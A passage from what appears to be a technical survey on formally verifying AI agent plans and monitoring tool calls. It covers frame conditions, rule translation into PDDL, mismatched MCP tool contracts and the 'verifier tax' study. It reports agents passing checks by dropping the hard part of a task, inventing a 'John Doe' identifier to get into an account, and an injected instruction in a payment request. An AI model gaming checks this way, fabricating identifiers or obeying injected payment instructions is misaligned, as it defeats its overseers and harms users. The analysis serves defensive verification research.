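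If the check is sound and the rules have no gaps, no unsafe plan passes, so b is zero. Even then, the proposer may pass the check by leaving out the difficult part of the task. For example, if it is told that variant (e) sends money to an untrusted account number, it may write a plan that only displays the invoice, which is safe but doesn't pay the supplier.

A reasonable compromise is to handle errors of form differently from policy violations. Messages about syntax, missing fields and types help the model fix honest mistakes and reveal little about the policy, so the checker can return them freely. After a policy violation, the system could allow one or two more attempts and then ask the user. SPA never retries, so it also discards plans that fail only on form. Developers could measure the remaining risk by recording how many attempts each accepted plan took and having people inspect a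 sample. If plans accepted on the fifth attempt are worse than those accepted on the first, the limit should be lower.

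## What a passed check leaves uncovered

A sound check guarantees that a plan satisfies the stated rules, provided the tools behave as described. A plan can pass every check and still do damage if a rule leaves something out or a tool does something that isn't in its description.

### Deleting two files

In Meijer's example, a user wants foo.txt and bar.txt deleted. The `delete_file` tool takes a pattern, and the model writes a plan with the single call `delete_file("*.txt")`. This is shorter than two separate calls, but the pattern matches every text file.

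To check this plan, a prover needs a contract for the tool and a formal goal. Let F be the set of files before the plan runs and F′ the set afterwards. A natural first attempt is:

- Tool: no file that matches the pattern is in F′.
- Goal: foo.txt ∉ F′ and bar.txt ∉ F′.

Both names match `*.txt`, so the prover can show that the plan achieves the goal. The checker accepts it, and the user loses all her other text files.

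The contract and the goal both lack a *frame condition*, which states what must stay the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified this difficulty in 1969 as the *frame problem*. Meijer adds a frame condition to the tool's contract:

for every file f that does not match the pattern, f ∈ F′ ⇔ f ∈ F

He writes that the plan then fails the check, but the tool's frame condition isn't enough by itself, because it protects only files that don't match the pattern, and every text file matches `*.txt`. The goal needs its own frame condition, protecting every file except foo.txt and bar.txt. The tool's condition is still necessary, because without it the prover can't rule out that deleting foo.txt also removes something else, or that deleting bar.txt afterwards brings foo.txt back.

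| Frame condition in | Plan that deletes `*.txt` | Plan that deletes foo.txt, then bar.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Accepted | Rejected |
| The tool's contract only | Accepted | Accepted |
| The goal only | Rejected | Rejected |
| Both | Rejected | Accepted |

Even with both conditions, the check covers only whether files exist. A tool that emptied all the other files would pass, and Claude Code once did this kind of damage to one of Meijer's source files. A goal could forbid every other change, but that is too strict for most tasks. Paying an invoice, for example, also changes the bank balance and adds an entry to the payment record. Whoever writes the goal therefore has to list the permitted changes. If the list is too short, the checker rejects good plans, which somebody will notice. A missing prohibition is worse because nobody may notice it until the files are gone.

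### From English to formal rules

A person or a model has to write these conditions, and Dantas and colleagues consider this step the main bottleneck in the field. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a notation from the 1990s for describing the available actions, the starting situation and the goal of a planning problem.

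In *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), models received an English description of a puzzle, such as restacking blocks or moving balls between rooms, along with formal definitions of the actions. They had to write the starting situation and the goal in PDDL. A program converted each answer and a reference answer into graphs and tested whether they matched, so a correct answer in an unusual form still counted. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1% were well-formed and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right one. Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, scored 34.2% after training on the task.

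These figures are a poor guide to how well models translate safety rules today. The models date from 2024, and they were translating tasks from three toy domains, not rules. Many of the errors were also the same mistake, adding object types that the definitions in the prompt didn't use. The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% is more informative than either number. A translation can be well-formed and solvable and still describe a different problem, so passing those checks is little evidence that it means the right thing.

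In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a rule by adding a one-sentence constraint to each puzzle about stacking blocks or finding a coin in a house. For example, anyone who moved the red block had to move the yellow block immediately afterwards. The model either wrote the plan itself or translated the puzzle and the constraint into a formal language, from which a solver derived the plan. The languages were PDDL; PDDL3, a later version with special syntax for constraints; code for the theorem prover Z3 (the SMT approach); and linear temporal logic.

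These are the shares of correct plans for Gemini 3 Flash, generally the strongest model they tested, with one attempt at each translation:

| Method | Blocks: without / with constraint | Coin: without / with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the plan | 98% / 59% | 93% / 57% |
| PDDL | 97% / 60% | 90% / 52% |
| PDDL3 | 95% / 58% | 93% / 48% |
| Z3 code | 42% / 24% | 75% / 40% |
| Temporal logic | not tested | 97% / 36% |

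The temporal logic test left out constraints on the starting situation, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others. A solver does the planning for all four formal languages, so most of the drop probably comes from bad translations. Huang and colleagues found no case in a sample of 20 where a bad translation led to a correct plan by luck, though this could happen.

The constraint about red and yellow blocks is one sentence long, but it is hard to translate because a PDDL action can test only the current situation, not what happened before. The translator has to add a fact such as "the red block has just moved", set it in the right actions and test it in all the others. If the translator forgets an action, the constraint isn't fully enforced. Soteria's call log similarly keeps the history needed for rules about past calls, but its designers had to build it only once.

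PDDL3's special syntax didn't help much. Most of the weaker models did worse with it than with plain PDDL, largely because they made more syntax errors in a language they had rarely seen. Gemini's score on the blocks puzzles rose to 76% with PDDL and 74% with PDDL3 when it translated the puzzle first, then added the constraint, and could use error messages to fix its code. Error messages don't help when a rule is well-formed but has the wrong meaning.

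Newer models probably translate rules better. Only about 2.5% of the conditions a model wrote for Lean4Agent contained errors. At that rate, a set of 98 rules, as in Soteria's evaluation, would still contain two or three mistakes, so it makes sense for people to check the rules a model drafts, as He and colleagues did.

### Do richer plan languages need richer rules?

Some rules don't need to change as plans get more complicated. For example, "Text from the secret folder must not reach the network" applies as written to both a three-step list and a recursive program, though the program may be harder to check.

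Rules about amounts, repetition and order need more detail as the plan language becomes more expressive. If a plan can make only one payment, a $500 cap on each payment limits the loss to $500. Once the language has loops, the same cap allows a hundred payments of $499, so the rule must cap the total. "Get approval before paying" is clear enough for one payment, but with a loop the rule must specify whether one approval covers every payment. If the plan gets the payee or the amount during the run, the rule must also require the user to approve the actual payee and amount.

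Dantas and colleagues point out that writing such rules takes expert effort, which doesn't scale to every field in which people use agents. An airline can spread that effort over thousands of similar requests, but a personal assistant gets a different request each time, and writing a formal goal for "pay the Acme invoice" would take longer than paying it. So people will mostly write general prohibitions, and a plan that pays last month's invoice instead of this month's will pass the check.

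### Tools that do more than their contracts state

A proof about a plan also relies on accurate descriptions of the plan's tools. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets anyone publish a server offering tools. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared tools' descriptions with their code and found a mismatch in 9.93% of tools. Of the 2,214 servers, 775 had at least one such tool. Relatively few servers accounted for many of the mismatches, so choosing servers carefully would avoid much of the problem.

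About a quarter of the mismatches were side effects that the description didn't mention. These are especially bad for a checker because they break the frame conditions its proofs depend on. If a tool described as reading an invoice also marks it as paid, a plan that only reads invoices would pass a check that forbids changing them, but running the plan would still mark them as paid.

Often the description doesn't give a checker enough information. MCP lets developers add safety annotations, for instance to mark a tool as read-only. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examined a random sample of 400 servers and found that 58.8% of the tools lacked these annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of servers. To stay sound, a checker has to assume that an unannotated tool might change anything, so it would reject many harmless plans.

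Runtime checks catch only some of these errors. Soteria stops if a tool's result violates its postcondition, but a hidden side effect may not appear in the result. Running the tool in a sandbox that blocks writes and network access is safer, because the restriction holds even if the tool's description is wrong. However, this doesn't work for tools that need to write data or use the network.

### Interfaces for models and verifiers

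Marron (2025), in *Trustworthy-by-Construction Agentic APIs*, argues that interfaces that are easy for people to use and for verifiers to analyse are also easy for models to use. The paper is a research proposal based on Bosque, a programming language designed to make programs easy to verify. Instead of leaving a tool's requirements in its documentation, a developer writes them into its definition. In simplified form, a payment tool might look like this:

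```
transfer(amount: USD, from: Account, to: Account)
  requires  amount > 0
  requires  amount <= PAYMENT_LIMIT
            or the user approved this payee and amount
```

The model and the verifier both work from this text. The type `USD` shows that the amount is in dollars, and the requirements show which steps must come before the call. Conditions on past events, such as the approval, are ordinary code that searches a list of events. Marron prefers this to temporal logic, which developers often find hard to write and which adds a second language to the system.

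One of Marron's examples is a request to pay Tom for half a lunch bill. The plan finds Tom's payment request, has a model work out the amount, and makes the transfer. Before anything runs, the verifier can determine that the amount might exceed the limit and that the plan never asks for approval. Marron recommends giving the proposer this general explanation instead of a specific failing case, such as a $200 bill with a $100 limit, because the proposer might patch only that case.

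In preliminary experiments with Gemini 2 and GPT-4, models wrote correct code about 20% more often with Bosque interfaces than with equivalent ones in TypeScript, a widely used language. This is surprising, given how badly models did with other unfamiliar notations, but Bosque looks much like TypeScript. Marron doesn't describe the tasks, so the result is only suggestive. The verifier checked three sample programs of up to 1,800 lines in less than 1.5 seconds each, without any added annotations, partly because Bosque has no loops and processes lists with built-in operations.

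A contract can be visible to everyone and still be incomplete. Marron imagines that Tom's payment request contains an instruction to pay him $1,000. A $100 limit would stop that payment, but it would allow a $90 payment obtained the same way.

### The verifier tax

Some researchers doubt that blocking rule violations helps agents finish their tasks safely. The best-known evidence is the study of customer-service agents that Dantas and colleagues cite, in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but agents mostly finished less than 5% of tasks safely and correctly. They call this the *verifier tax* and attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes.

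The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), tested two small open-weight models on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, in 2,970 runs. In the basic version, the model made tool calls directly. In the others, the same model also served as planner and verifier, and in one of these the verifier had explicit safety rules. The verifier could reject a call and give a reason, but after three rejections in one turn, the last proposed call went ahead.

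| Model and tasks | No verifier: all successes / safe successes | Verifier with safety rules: all successes / safe successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Two weak models had safe success rates (SSR) close to zero without a verifier, and adding one helped little but never lowered them. These figures don't support the finding that Dantas and colleagues list as "Enforcement reduces SSR".

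The 94% figure comes from one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, and counts individual proposals. A single violation makes the whole run unsafe, so stopping most of the bad proposals isn't enough.

The most common violation was using invented identifiers. In one run, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. This run had no verifier, so the agent wasn't trying to get around a block. The verifier might not have stopped the lookup, because its instructions required it to approve every tool that searches for data. The failure looks more like a gap in the rules than proof that blocking can't work.

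Sah and colleagues also emphasise how rarely agents recovered after a block, but the agents usually failed even without a rejection. Across the versions with a verifier, runs with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no errors. The versions with a planner and verifier differed more clearly in token use, which was 2.0 to 2.8 times as high.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the verifier tax as "Very Low" on GRADE, a four-level system developed in medicine, because it rests on one study with methodological limits in one narrow domain. This rating means the true figure is likely to be substantially different. Seven of the survey's nine main claims, including the PDDL figures, are rated "Very Low", and none is rated "High". Even these ratings are fairly generous, because Dantas and colleagues start each claim at "High" and lower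 it one level for each kind of weakness, while GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low".

### Recovery with a verified plan

An agent that gets only a refusal has to find another route by itself. Sah and colleagues suggest that verifiers should also return guidance on how to continue safely. In one of their airline runs, the verifier rejected a booking change with a message that the agent first had to confirm the customer's identity. The agent asked for the missing details and then completed the task.

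Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that steers a model towards a permitted call as the model writes it. Agent-C translates the rules into logic and uses a solver to block any continuation that would break them. With GPT-5, conformance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. So enforcement doesn't have to make an agent less useful, at least with a capable model. However, Agent-C corrects one action at a time, and a permitted action can still lead to a dead end.

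A verified plan can help with this because the checker has already examined the steps that follow. If the executor skips a required check and the monitor blocks its next call, the plan shows which check is missing and what to do after each possible answer. Soteria works this way, and its monitor raised both success and conformance. But if a tool breaks its contract, the proof no longer applies, and the agent needs a new plan that starts from the current situation. Sometimes the agent shouldn't complete the request at all. In another of Sah and colleagues' runs, a customer demanded a refund that the policy didn't allow, and the correct outcome was to refuse and hand the case to a person.

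A plan can't make up for a missing rule, since the proposer may write an invented identifier into the plan itself. Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session. SPA's flow check wouldn't catch an invented account number, because it gives every fixed value in the plan the same label as the user's request. This treats any value written before the model reads outside data as trustworthy, which is a reasonable defence against attackers but not against the model's own mistakes. A hidden constructor, like the one for the `Payee` type, prevents invented payees because a program can get a payee only from the user's list.
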